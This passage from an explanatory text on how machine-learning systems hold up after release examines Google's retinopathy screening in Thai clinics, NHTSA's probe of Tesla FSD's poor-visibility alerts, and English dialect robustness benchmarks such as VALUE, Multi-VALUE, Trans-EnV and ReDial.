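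### Photographs from eleven clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand has around 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retinal specialists, so nurses photograph patients' retinas in local clinics and specialists elsewhere examine the pictures.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) reported in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* that nurses usually emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks and got answers one to two weeks later. Most nurses felt able to spot the disease but didn't know how to grade its severity. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* puts the total wait at up to ten weeks, compared with about ten minutes for the software.

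Engadget reports that the software was 90% accurate in the lab. Google and its Thai partners had also checked it against local conditions before the clinic trial. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared it with the people who routinely grade photographs in Thailand's national screening programme. This comparison tested the software on a natural shift, since the patients differed from those in the original training data, but it could not show how nurses would manage when using the software.

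Researchers visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai over eight months (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). They watched nurses screen patients and interviewed the nurses about their work. At the same time, a separate study measured the software's accuracy on patients who had agreed to take part under medical supervision.

The software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *MIT Technology Review*'s report on the study. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and, to keep its answers accurate, designed it to reject images below a certain quality. The nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Some photographs were blurred or had dark areas that could hide the parts of the eye needed for a diagnosis.

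If the software rejected a photograph, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses lost time retaking or editing rejected pictures, and were especially frustrated when they believed the eye was healthy and the trip unnecessary. Slow internet connections caused further delays because the software ran on remote computers. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients".

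The software also had benefits. Beede reports that nurses could identify a positive result confidently and on the spot, which led to quicker referrals. Doctors tended to dismiss nurses' own readings, and some nurses had hoped to use the software's results to back them up.

### Accuracy in the screening programme

The accuracy results appeared two years later in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), which followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites from December 2018 to March 2020. The fieldwork probably accompanied this study. The software gave its results during the visit, and regional retina specialists checked every image afterwards as a safeguard. The researchers then compared the software's and the regional specialists' readings with a reference diagnosis from a panel of other specialists.

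The table gives the results for retinopathy severe enough to threaten sight.

| Measure | Software (%) | Regional specialists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7 | 93.5 |
| Sensitivity (share of patients with the disease who were flagged) | 91.4 | 84.8 |
| Specificity (share of patients without it who were cleared) | 95.4 | 95.5 |
| Share of flagged patients who had the disease | 79.2 | 75.6 |

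Only the difference in sensitivity is too large to be easily explained by chance. The published figures imply that roughly 16% of the patients had sight-threatening disease. At that rate, 1,000 patients would include about 160 cases. The software would find about 146 of them and the specialists about 136, and each would wrongly flag just under 40 people.

The software's accuracy held up well, at 90% in the lab and 94.7% in the clinic. These figures may not measure the same task, so they don't show that accuracy improved, but they don't suggest a sharp drop either. The system "fell short", as Engadget put it, mainly because too few photographs were usable and the service was slow.

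Readers can learn little from the accuracy figures about the photographs that failed. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure combines referrals for signs of eye disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images. The study also excluded people whose eyes nobody could photograph, so the results apply to a group somewhat easier to screen than patients as a whole.

Google has since taken the software, now called ARDA, to other countries. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* reports that it has screened over 200,000 patients worldwide. That figure doesn't show how accurate the software has been or how many photographs it has rejected.

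### When a system can refuse to answer

ImageNet-C and the other corruption benchmarks require an answer for every image. A system that can refuse needs two scores. Suppose it gives each photograph x a quality score q(x) and accepts the photograph only if the score reaches a threshold t. The share of all photographs that receive a correct answer is then:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{P}\big(q(x)\ge t\big)}_{\text{share accepted}}\times\underbrace{\mathbb{P}\big(f(x)=y\mid q(x)\ge t\big)}_{\text{accuracy when accepted}}$$

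A system that accepts 79% of photographs and is right about 95% of those gives a correct answer for 75% of the total. Raising the threshold for accepting a photograph usually improves accuracy on the accepted photographs and reduces the share accepted. A developer who reports only that accuracy can therefore make a system look more robust by having it reject more photographs.

Refusing to classify an image is sometimes right. If blur hides the damaged part of a retina, no reader can diagnose the damage from that image. Some ImageNet-C images at the highest severity are also too corrupted to identify, but a classifier gets no credit for recognising that the object is no longer visible.

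How often a system should refuse depends on what happens next. Let p be the chance that its answer is wrong, and suppose that a wrong answer does harm $c_{\text{error}}$ and a refusal does harm $c_{\text{refusal}}$. Refusing does less harm on average when:

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{refusal}}}{c_{\text{error}}}$$

If a wrong answer is 50 times as harmful as a wasted trip, the system should refuse whenever the chance of error exceeds 2%. But the harm of a refusal can be reduced. Under the study's original rules, every patient with an ungradable photograph was sent to an ophthalmologist. Beede's team changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed these photographs together with the patients' medical records instead. This spared some patients a trip without changing the classifier, and made a cautious threshold easier to justify.

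Nurses also respond to a rejected picture by taking another, which a benchmark with a fixed set of images doesn't capture. Other clinics have made retakes a standard step. *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis, Reflex Dilation* reviews 1,052 patients screened in primary care with a different system, IDx-DR. When the first photographs were ungradable, staff gave the patient eye drops to widen the pupils, photographed the eyes again and reran the software. For such a clinic, the useful measures are how many patients have a result by the end of the visit and how long it took.

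Image quality also depends on the clinic. Beede found that lighting differed between clinics, and that clinicians' judgments of which images are gradable vary with their equipment and experience. As with the hospitals in WILDS, an average can hide the site where the system works worst. An overall refusal rate of 20% could mean 20% at every clinic, or 5% in one with a dark, quiet room and 35% in a crowded one. Places with more resources have this difficulty too. MDedge reports that primary care clinics at Temple University's health system in the United States also struggled to take usable retinal photographs, and that robotic cameras might remove some of the user error.

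### Glare, fog and dust on the road

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person has to supervise it and take over when necessary. If FSD can't rely on a poor image, it has to warn the driver early enough for them to take over. This leaves less time than in eye screening, where a nurse can retake the photograph, because a car at 110 km/h travels about 30 metres every second.

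The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. It finished the first phase on 18 March 2026 and moved to a more detailed engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* notes that the agency must take this step before pursuing a recall.

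According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021. It also introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and alert the driver. The investigation concerns this software and covers nine crashes, in which the agency counts one death and one injury.

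In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further similar crashes. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started work on an update to the software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though that doesn't necessarily mean it would have prevented them. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it wrote that the available data raised concerns about both the original and the updated version. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

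### What caused the crashes

The regulator's documents show that these crashes happened in poor visibility and that, in those it reviewed, a proper warning was missing or late. Whether the lack of a timely warning caused the crashes is not established. A crash of this kind involves several failures in a row: the cameras capture poor images, FSD fails to detect the vehicle ahead, the software doesn't warn the driver in time, and the driver doesn't step in. An earlier warning might have prevented some of the crashes, depending on how quickly each driver would have reacted.

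NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, asked how long the software takes to recognise a hazard such as fog after it comes into view, how long it then takes to issue an alert, and how long after that FSD hands over control. It also asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. ImageNet-C cannot measure these times and distances, because its simulated fog does not account for distance and it sets no time limit for classifying an image.

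In its letter, NHTSA asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. A less noticeable alert could leave drivers worse informed even if the software detects poor visibility just as reliably. The agency also asked whether Tesla had made any changes since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause. If Tesla made the check less sensitive for that reason, it faced the same choice of threshold as Google but chose a more lenient one. The letter does not show that Tesla made such a change.

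Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The letter doesn't disclose the document's findings, and nothing published so far shows that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. Tesla has said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare, and NHTSA has asked for the test results.

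NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may also not have known that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities. The letter lists public statements that could encourage too much trust, including Elon Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions", which he posted in reply to someone who said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

Nine crashes also can't show how risky FSD is in fog. To measure that risk, NHTSA would need to know how many miles people drive with FSD in poor visibility, and how often they crash without it in the same conditions. It has asked for mileage by driving mode, but not by weather. The crash count may be too low, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling made it impossible to identify all crashes uniformly. NHTSA is examining six more recent incidents that may be related. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, and the investigation appears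 to have still been open in early December, with no recall announced.

### Do robustness scores predict performance after release?

Neither case directly shows whether robustness scores carry over to deployed systems. The Thai studies and NHTSA's documents don't give corruption-benchmark scores for the systems they cover, and the benchmark studies in earlier sections didn't track how their models performed in use. The argument for expecting scores to carry over therefore rests mostly on comparisons between test sets, which gave mixed results.

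Researchers could test directly whether the models with the best benchmark scores make the fewest errors and refusals in clinics. They would run several models with known scores on the same clinics' photographs as they arrive, but show the nurses only one model's answers. This would still miss part of the effect of release, because the nurses would retake only the pictures that that one model rejected.

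NHTSA's letter to Tesla could lead to something close to such a comparison for one system. In it, NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust Tesla's training and test sets contain, and how many correct detections, misses and false alarms the visibility check produced. Comparing those figures with the crash records would show whether the check had looked reliable in testing before it failed on the road. The public may never see the figures, however, because Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential.

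## VALUE and Multi-VALUE: rewriting English test sets by dialect rules

The nearest text equivalent of ImageNet-C is a Standard American English test set that a program has rewritten in another dialect. The program changes the grammar of each sentence by rule and keeps the original answers. VALUE does this for African American Vernacular English, and Multi-VALUE extends the method to 50 dialects. Grammar is harder to alter than pixels because the same change can be correct in one sentence and wrong in another.

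### One sentence through three rules

Both systems start with a parser, a program that labels each word's part of speech and links the word to the one it depends on. Each rule changes the sentence only where the parser's output matches the rule's pattern. An example input is "Maria is a teacher, and she doesn't have a car."

1. Speakers of African American English can drop "is" and "are" where standard English allows a contraction. "Maria's a teacher" is possible, so the first half becomes "Maria a teacher". In "I know where Maria is", no contraction is possible and the verb has to stay.
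2. Verbs need not change with the subject, so "she doesn't" becomes "she don't".
3. The rule for double negatives, known as negative concord, looks for the object of a negated verb and checks that it is indefinite. "A car" qualifies and becomes "no car", but "the car" would stay as it is.

The result is "Maria a teacher, and she don't have no car." If the task is to decide whether the sentence implies that Maria has no car, the correct answer is yes for both versions.

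VALUE had no rule for habitual "be", a well-known feature of African American English that marks something that happens regularly, so "she be working" means that she usually works. Speakers who checked VALUE's output pointed out where it would fit. Multi-VALUE's published list doesn't include a rule for it either. Standard English often leaves it to the context whether an action is habitual, so parsing a sentence gives little evidence of where this "be" belongs.

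VALUE also replaces words. To find pairs of equivalents, Ziems and colleagues used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the company it keeps, in this case in tweets. They started from a set S of ten known spelling pairs, such as "with" and "wit", and averaged the differences between the two embeddings, x and y, in each pair:

$$c=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}(x_i-y_i)$$

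They then looked for other pairs of similar words whose difference pointed in nearly the same direction as c. After removing bad matches such as "mom" and "gramps" by hand, they had 1,988 pairs. The program replaces every listed word it finds, choosing at random when a word has several variants.

### VALUE: eleven features of African American English

VALUE rewrites seven tasks from GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests. Speakers from the Black community in Atlanta judged the rewritten sentences. For every rule they checked, a majority of the three judges accepted at least 91% of the changes. All three accepted fewer, from 58% of the changes that replaced "there is" with "it's" or "dey" to 85% of those that dropped the possessive 's.

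The judges checked only grammatical changes, not word replacements. The team also excluded from the check the rule that adds "ass", as in "a cold-ass day". Linguists have documented this as regular grammar, but the judges found it sensitive. In SST-2, GLUE's sentiment test of movie reviews, the word replacements altered 64% of the sentences and the "ass" rule altered 31%.

The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on five of the tasks. The first three score columns are for a model trained only on standard English, and the last is for one trained on both the standard and the rewritten examples.

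| Task | Original (%) | Grammar rewritten (%) | Grammar and words (%) | Grammar and words, trained on both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 83.6 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 83.6 |
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 92.8 | 92.0 | 91.4 | 92.3 |
| QQP: do two questions mean the same? | 90.9 | 89.8 | 89.5 | 90.1 |
| SST-2: is a review positive? | 94.6 | 93.2 | 92.4 | 93.9 |
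| RTE: a small test similar to MNLI | 66.4 | 66.4 | 67.8 | 69.1 |

The drops are small, at most 2.2 percentage points, although the drop on SST-2 means about 40% more errors. The score on RTE rose, which Ziems and colleagues attribute to the small size of the dataset. They also built a test set of sentences that speakers approved or rewrote. The model scored 92.0% on the SST-2 part, about the same as on the program's output. But that part has only 592 sentences, so chance could move the score by about two points.

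To find out which features cause errors, the team measured how often a rule T turned a correct answer on MNLI into a wrong one:

$$r_T=\frac{\text{pairs answered correctly before } T \text{ and wrongly after}}{\text{pairs answered correctly before } T \text{ that } T \text{ alters}}$$

The rate was 2.9% for uninflected verbs, 4.2% for dropped auxiliaries, 5.9% for word replacements and 6.9% for negative concord. These rates are far above the overall drop of 0.8 points because they leave out answers that change from wrong to right, and because most sentences contain only a few of the features. With negative concord, the most common error was calling two unrelated statements a contradiction, possibly because the model treats negative words as a sign of contradiction.

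### Multi-VALUE: fifty dialects

*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) draws its rules from the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE), a database in which linguists have rated how common each of 235 grammatical features is in each variety. It has rules for 189 of the features, including at least 80% of those recorded for each dialect. The program always applies features that eWAVE rates as pervasive or obligatory, and it applies moderately common ones 60% of the time and rare ones 30% of the time. Some rules change a sentence a lot. In Colloquial Singapore English, for example, "John was scolded by his boss" can become "John give his boss scold".

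To validate the rules, 72 speakers of ten dialects judged about 19,000 sentence pairs. The speakers were recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk and took a short grammar quiz to check that they spoke the dialect they had named. Each of the 92 rules with enough judgments was more than 81% accurate, and 55 of them were 100% accurate. The other 97 rules have no reported accuracy. The judges were unevenly spread across dialects, with 29 speakers of Chicano English, 11 of Indian English, one of Urban African American English and none of Colloquial Singapore English.

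The main test is CoQA, in which a model reads a passage and answers a series of questions about it. The program rewrites only the questions, as if a dialect speaker were asking about a text in standard English. The F1 score measures how many words the model's answer shares with the reference answer. The table gives RoBERTa's scores after ordinary training and after training on questions rewritten in the dialect being tested.

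| Dialect of the questions | F1, ordinary training | Drop | F1, trained on that dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 81.8 | – | – |
| Chicano | 81.5 | 0.3 | 81.5 |
| Appalachian | 79.1 | 2.7 | 81.8 |
| Urban African American | 76.6 | 5.2 | 81.1 |
| Indian | 76.1 | 5.7 | 80.3 |
| Colloquial Singapore | 68.8 | 13.0 | 80.2 |

The paper reports larger percentages because it divides each drop by the dialect score, so the 13-point drop for Singapore English becomes 18.9%. The tiny drop for Chicano English is weak evidence of robustness because the rules changed only 21.6% of the questions, compared with about 85% for Indian English.

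CoQA questions build on earlier ones, so a wrong answer could lead to mistakes on later questions that the program had not changed. The model also sometimes misidentified the type of question, for instance answering with a noun phrase when a yes/no question had lost its "did" or "is".

Other tasks showed similar or larger losses. Ziems and colleagues also tested models that turn questions into database queries. The largest produced a query with the right result for 75.6% of the standard English questions, 66.5% of the Indian English ones and 64.9% of the Singapore English ones. When a model translated into German, its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 39.6 on standard English to 22.3 on Singapore English.

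### Questions corrected by speakers

Ziems and colleagues then asked Chicano and Indian English speakers to correct the rewritten CoQA questions. The speakers accepted 82.7% of the Chicano English questions but only 66.1% of the Indian English ones. They rephrased the rest or took out the bad changes. The individual rules are highly accurate, but errors add up when several rules alter the same question. If each of four changes has a 95% chance of being right, the whole question has only an 81% chance.

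On the corrected questions, RoBERTa scored 81.6 for Chicano English, almost the same as on the program's version. For Indian English it scored 77.7, a drop of 4.1 points from standard English, compared with 5.7 on the program's version. The program therefore overstated the Indian English loss by more than a third, although the direction and rough size were correct.

This is good evidence for the method, but the speakers were editing the program's output. Someone asking a question from scratch might use fewer of these features or different words, and neither version of the test would measure how well a model handles such questions.

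### Dialect or just odd text?

A model may fail on a rewritten sentence because it can't handle the dialect, or because nobody would write that sentence. Some of VALUE's output is broken. The program turned "I don't really care for snow peas" into "i don't really care fa snow no peas", and "has not been solved" into "done not been solved". Other rewrites are grammatical but misleading. In a pair about finding the right church, the program changed "right" to "rite", which is a fairly common spelling in tweets but can also mean a religious ceremony. Ziems and colleagues call this example unfair.

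Even correct changes can be too frequent, as in VALUE's rewrites. Multi-VALUE's probabilities reduce this problem but depend on eWAVE's ratings, which don't always match current usage. In *Should LLMs, like, Generate How Users Talk?* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026), native linguists rated the same features again and agreed with eWAVE only 34% of the time. eWAVE also draws mainly on interviews, and according to the *Multi-VALUE* project page, features of speech can look unnatural in writing.

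Ziems and colleagues argue that Multi-VALUE's scores are a lower bound on how well a model would do with real speakers. That seems right if the rewritten text differs from real usage only in having too much dialect grammar. But Multi-VALUE leaves out vocabulary, and it can't reproduce spellings that linguists haven't recorded. A model that handles Indian English grammar may still misinterpret Indian English words, so real questions could also be harder than the rewritten ones.

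Rules can even produce too little dialect. In work on Korean dialects, *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) applied markers collected from spoken conversation to written prose. The rules were applicable only 22% to 62% as often in the prose as in real speech. Applying every rule at every opportunity didn't close the gap, because the list of markers was too short. A rewritten test can therefore overuse the features it has rules for and still contain less dialect than real speech.

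The program also can't rewrite everything. In *EnDive* (2025), which used Multi-VALUE on 12 test sets, it rewrote every item into African American English. For Indian, Jamaican, Chicano and Colloquial Singapore English, it rewrote only 11.6% of the items in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and 36% to 42% of those in BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about passages. A score on the rewritten items may not represent the whole test.

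To help separate the effect of dialect from that of unfamiliar text, researchers could make the same number of changes to each sentence using rules that belong to no dialect, such as moving "the" to the end of a phrase, and measure how far accuracy falls. If it fell as much as with the dialect rules, the drop would mostly reflect unfamiliar text. This control would be most useful for Singapore English, which has the largest drop on CoQA. Ziems and colleagues suspect that much of that drop comes from two frequent features, dropped prepositions and "one" as a relative pronoun ("The cake John buy one always very nice to eat"). The rule for "one" is among those without a reported accuracy.

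### Training on rewritten text

The rewriting program can also produce training data, which recovers most of the accuracy lost on the rewritten tests. In VALUE, training on both the original and rewritten data recovered 1.5 of the 2.2 points lost on SST-2 and all of the 0.8 points lost on MNLI. Freezing the model and training only a small add-on for the dialect takes less compute but was much less reliable. It matched full training on SST-2 but scored 86.0% instead of 91.8% on QNLI. In Multi-VALUE, training on rewritten Singapore English recovered 11.4 of the 13.0 points lost.

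These figures have the same weakness as ImageNet-C scores from a network trained on the same corruptions. The same program generated the training and test questions, so a model can improve by learning the program's patterns, including its errors. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* names this risk in its title. The speaker-corrected questions give a better estimate. Training on rewritten Indian English raised RoBERTa's score on them from 77.7 to 80.5, recovering 2.8 of the 4.1 lost points, or about two thirds. The recovery on the program's own questions was about three quarters, so most of the benefit remained after the corrections.

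Training on one dialect sometimes helps with another. Training on Appalachian English raised the score on African American English from 76.6 to 79.6, and training on Singapore English raised the score on Indian English from 76.1 to 79.4. But a model trained on Indian English scored 67.2 on Singapore English, slightly below the ordinary model's 68.8. A model trained on a mixture of all the features scored fairly evenly, with at least 78.5 on every dialect, but its score on standard English fell by 1.2 points. That may be a reasonable trade-off for a service whose users speak many dialects.

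### Trans-EnV: language models as rewriters

Writing a rule for every feature takes a lot of work, and language models can rewrite text more freely. In 2022, Ziems and colleagues tried a rewriting model based on GPT-2 and found that it invented or dropped important details. For example, it turned a sentence saying that the real market for filters is Dilbert's boss, not Mom and Dad, into "Dilbert not a momma or a dad lmao". Later models do better. *AAVENUE* (2024) used GPT-4o-mini to translate five tasks into African American English and reports results better than or comparable to VALUE's. But *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) advises against using language models for this, because they exaggerate dialect features and imitate how outsiders think a group talks. It recommends purpose-built tools such as Multi-VALUE. VALUE also remains in use,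 and *DiaLLM* (2026) tests models on both VALUE and text that dialect speakers wrote.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Trans-EnV*, combined the two approaches. They took features from eWAVE and had GPT-4 write a guideline for each. Each guideline has one step to check whether the feature fits a sentence and another to apply it. A second language model follows the guidelines one at a time. After each change, a third model checks whether the meaning is the same, and the system discards the change if it isn't.

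The team rewrote six benchmarks in 38 varieties of English. Eighteen are dialects, and the other 20 imitate English learners with ten different first languages, each at two skill levels. For the learner varieties, the team looked for grammatical habits in learners' essays and replaced difficult words with easier ones. The table shows average scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven models tested. All seven are far behind the best models of late 2026.

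| Benchmark | Original (%) | Dialects (%) | Learners, basic level (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC: school science | 97.5 | 96.8 | 87.8 |
| TruthfulQA: common misconceptions | 81.0 | 79.4 | 73.5 |
| GSM8K: arithmetic word problems | 96.1 | 94.0 | 76.7 |
| WinoGrande: choosing which of two things a sentence refers to | 91.1 | 79.4 | 44.6 |

Lee and colleagues report maximum drops of 12.5% for dialects and 46.3% for learner English. Both figures appear to come from WinoGrande and to be averages over many varieties, so the drop for a single dialect can be larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 68.3% on WinoGrande in Newfoundland English. On most of the other benchmarks, dialect lowered the models' scores by only a point or two.

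Difficulty alone can't explain the WinoGrande scores for learner English. Each question has two options, so a model that guessed would get about 50%, but all seven models averaged less. The rewriting may have removed or reversed the clue that settles the answer, or the scoring may have rejected answers in an unexpected form. The GSM8K scores are suspect for a different reason. The models scored between 91% and 96% on the originals, yet six of the seven averaged between 74.9% and 76.7% on the basic-level learner versions. We would expect the scores of models of different ability to fall by different amounts, unless about a quarter of the problems no longer had a clear answer. This can happen when the program removes small words. In one of the paper's examples, "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" becomes "Joe has twice many car Robert".

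The human checks were too limited to rule this out. Three people with academic-level English judged 25 rewrites from each of six candidate models and accepted 23 of the 25 from the model that the team used. They checked whether each rewrite followed the guideline and kept the meaning, but not whether a speaker of the dialect would say it. In a separate test, the meaning checker had a precision of 83.6%, so about one in six of the changes it accepted had altered the meaning. Items had about two changes on average. If the errors are independent, only about 70% of items with two changes would keep their original meaning.

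Lee and colleagues also found that models lose more accuracy on dialects whose grammar is further from standard English. This pattern could come from a real dialect effect or from faulty rewriting. The program has to make more changes to produce a more distant dialect, and each change could damage the question.

### MDial: words, spelling and grammar

Oh and colleagues built MDial, which a later version of the paper calls DialectLLM, partly in response to such problems. It covers nine national varieties of English and changes vocabulary and spelling as well as grammar. In Irish English, for example, a "linen closet" becomes a "hot press". Trans-EnV did not change "linen closet". It also rewrote "Do you have any tips" as "Thou have any tips", which Irish annotators called archaic.

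Language models generated candidate word and spelling pairs, and native linguists decided which were genuine and how common each was. The linguists also judged which features a chatbot should use in its own replies, since it may need to understand a word like "youse" without using it. Depending on the dialect, they rejected up to 90% of the eWAVE features for use in replies.

To check the result, Oh and colleagues recruited three other native speakers for each of six dialects and showed them conversations rewritten by MDial and Trans-EnV. The speakers preferred MDial's version about 99% of the time. This is strong evidence that MDial's rewrites are more natural than Trans-EnV's, but the study would need to compare them with conversations people wrote themselves to show how close they come to real usage.

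In MDial's benchmark, models name the dialect of a conversation or choose the reply that fits it. The best of 17 models averaged about 70%. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, identified Canadian English correctly only 33% of the time and labelled it American nearly as often. Oh and colleagues argue that such mistakes lead to others. For example, a British shopper who asks for white "pants" wants underwear, not trousers, so the dialect changes the correct answer. But a model can interpret an arithmetic problem correctly without identifying where the user comes from.

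Training on MDial's conversations raised the accuracy of two smaller models from about 30% to 90% on short conversations from the same generator. Oh and colleagues also tested a trained model on the International Corpus of English, a collection of real speech and writing, after removing passages with place names or currencies that revealed the country. Its accuracy at naming the dialect rose from 38.9% to 58.3%. This gain was about a third of the gain on generated text, though the two tests cover somewhat different dialects and kinds of language.

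## BESSTIE and ReDial: dialect text written by speakers

Researchers can collect human-written dialect text or commission it. BESSTIE consists of existing online reviews and forum comments from Australia, India and Britain. For ReDial, speakers of African American English rewrote existing reasoning questions. Collected text shows how people normally write, but texts from different countries also differ in topic, length and tone, so a gap in scores may have little to do with dialect. With paired rewrites, the question stays the same, so a gap is easier to attribute to the wording, but people writing on request may not write as they normally would.

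### BESSTIE: reviews and forum comments

For *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024) collected Google reviews of places in Australian, Indian and British cities, leaving out tourist attractions to avoid reviews by visitors. They kept only two-star and four-star reviews, because a small model could tell one-star from five-star reviews almost perfectly. They also collected comments from Reddit forums about each country.

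One annotator per variety labelled each text as positive or negative and as sarcastic or not. Two of these three annotators co-wrote the paper. A second annotator then labelled 50 texts per variety. Agreement between the first and second annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.61 to 0.79 for sentiment and from 0.47 to 0.63 for sarcasm. This disagreement limits how closely any model can match the sarcasm labels.

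The team also asked an Indian and a British annotator to guess the variety of 300 texts. The kappa between their guesses and the true source was 0.41 for the Indian annotator and 0.34 for the British one. The annotators agreed with each other most often on Indian texts, so many of the Australian and British texts probably contain few signs of where the writer comes from.

Srirag and colleagues finetuned nine language models with 134 million to 72 billion parameters. The table shows the models' average macro F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the two labels) when each was trained and tested on the same variety.

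| Task | Australian | Indian | British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Google reviews | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment, Reddit comments | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Sarcasm, Reddit comments | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Indian English has the lowest score in every row, but the sarcasm gap may not reflect dialect at all. In the data, 42% of the Australian comments are sarcastic, compared with 22% of the British and 13% of the Indian ones. A classifier that caught 70% of sarcastic comments and wrongly flagged 20% of the others in every country would have a macro F1 of 0.75 for Australia, 0.72 for Britain and 0.66 for India, because false alarms make up more of the flagged comments where sarcasm is rare. The real scores are in the same order, with smaller gaps between them.

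About three quarters of the Google reviews are positive in all three countries, so the share of positive reviews doesn't explain the 30-point gap. Indian reviews average 44 words, compared with 64 for Australian and 72 for British ones, so they may contain fewer clues to sentiment. Some of the finetuning may also have gone wrong. The largest model, Qwen2.5, averaged only 0.45 on the reviews, about the same as labelling every review positive would score. In a preliminary trial with star ratings as labels, a small model scored 0.79 on Australian, 0.76 on Indian and 0.81 on British reviews, a gap of at most 5 points.

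Srirag and colleagues then looked at texts that Mistral, their best model, had misclassified. They found 97 dialect features, such as missing articles, in 90 Indian texts but only 9 in 70 Australian ones. To show that these features cause errors, they would also need to count them in the texts that Mistral classified correctly, where Indian writers presumably use them too.

*DialectLLM* (2026), the paper on MDial, similarly warns that models may respond to the beliefs or values expressed in texts from the International Corpus of English, and not only to their dialect.

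### ReDial: the same question in two dialects

In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) avoided most of these problems by pairing each dialect question with its original. They hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 questions from seven benchmarks on programming, arithmetic, logic and planning. For example, "How much money is John missing" became "How much money John be missin'". Speakers with a background in computer science rewrote the programming tasks. All 13 speakers had to leave numbers, units and names unchanged, but could add filler words.

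A second speaker checked that each rewrite sounded natural and edited it if necessary. People who did not speak the dialect checked that the essential information was still there, and GPT-4o flagged suspicious rewrites for another manual check.

The table shows the share of questions that some of the models answered correctly.

| Model | Standard English (%) | African American English (%) |
|---|---|---|
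| o1 | 89.2 | 86.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3 | 59.9 |

Across all the models, the average score without step-by-step instructions fell from 59.7% to 52.9%. Among the stronger models, o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, had the smallest drop. The tests date from late 2024, and all these models are far behind the best of late 2026.

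About 80% of GPT-4o's drop comes from one benchmark, AsyncHow, where the task is to find the shortest time needed to finish a set of steps when some can run in parallel. GPT-4o's score fell from 78.3% to 31.2% on AsyncHow and by about 3 points on average on the other six benchmarks. When Lin and colleagues told it to reason step by step, it answered 66.2% of the rewritten AsyncHow questions correctly, so it must have interpreted most of them correctly. Perhaps the casual wording had led it to answer immediately instead of working through the steps.

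Even paired rewrites can change more than dialect. In one programming task, the speaker added an explanation of why each example should return True or False. Additions like this could make a task easier, and may help explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 84.8% of the rewritten HumanEval tasks but 78.7% of the originals.

Other rewrites may contain mistakes. Lin and colleagues describe an arithmetic question in which GPT-4o confused two comparisons. The rewritten question says that a man sold 4 fewer boxes of apple pie on Saturday than on Sunday, and that on Sunday he sold "15 more boxes of apple pie". Read literally, these statements contradict each other. The original probably said "15 boxes". If so, the rewrite caused GPT-4o's error.

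The original questions are also public, and a model that had memorised them would probably lose accuracy on any rewording. Researchers could measure this effect by having speakers of standard English rewrite the same questions in a casual style, then comparing the drop in accuracy with the drop on the dialect versions.

### Comparing speakers' text with a program's

Lin and colleagues also used Multi-VALUE's rules to insert African American English grammar into the standard questions. For four of the five models they tested this way, even the highest density of inserted features generally lowered scores much less than the speakers' rewrites did. The exception was Phi-3-Mini, a small model.

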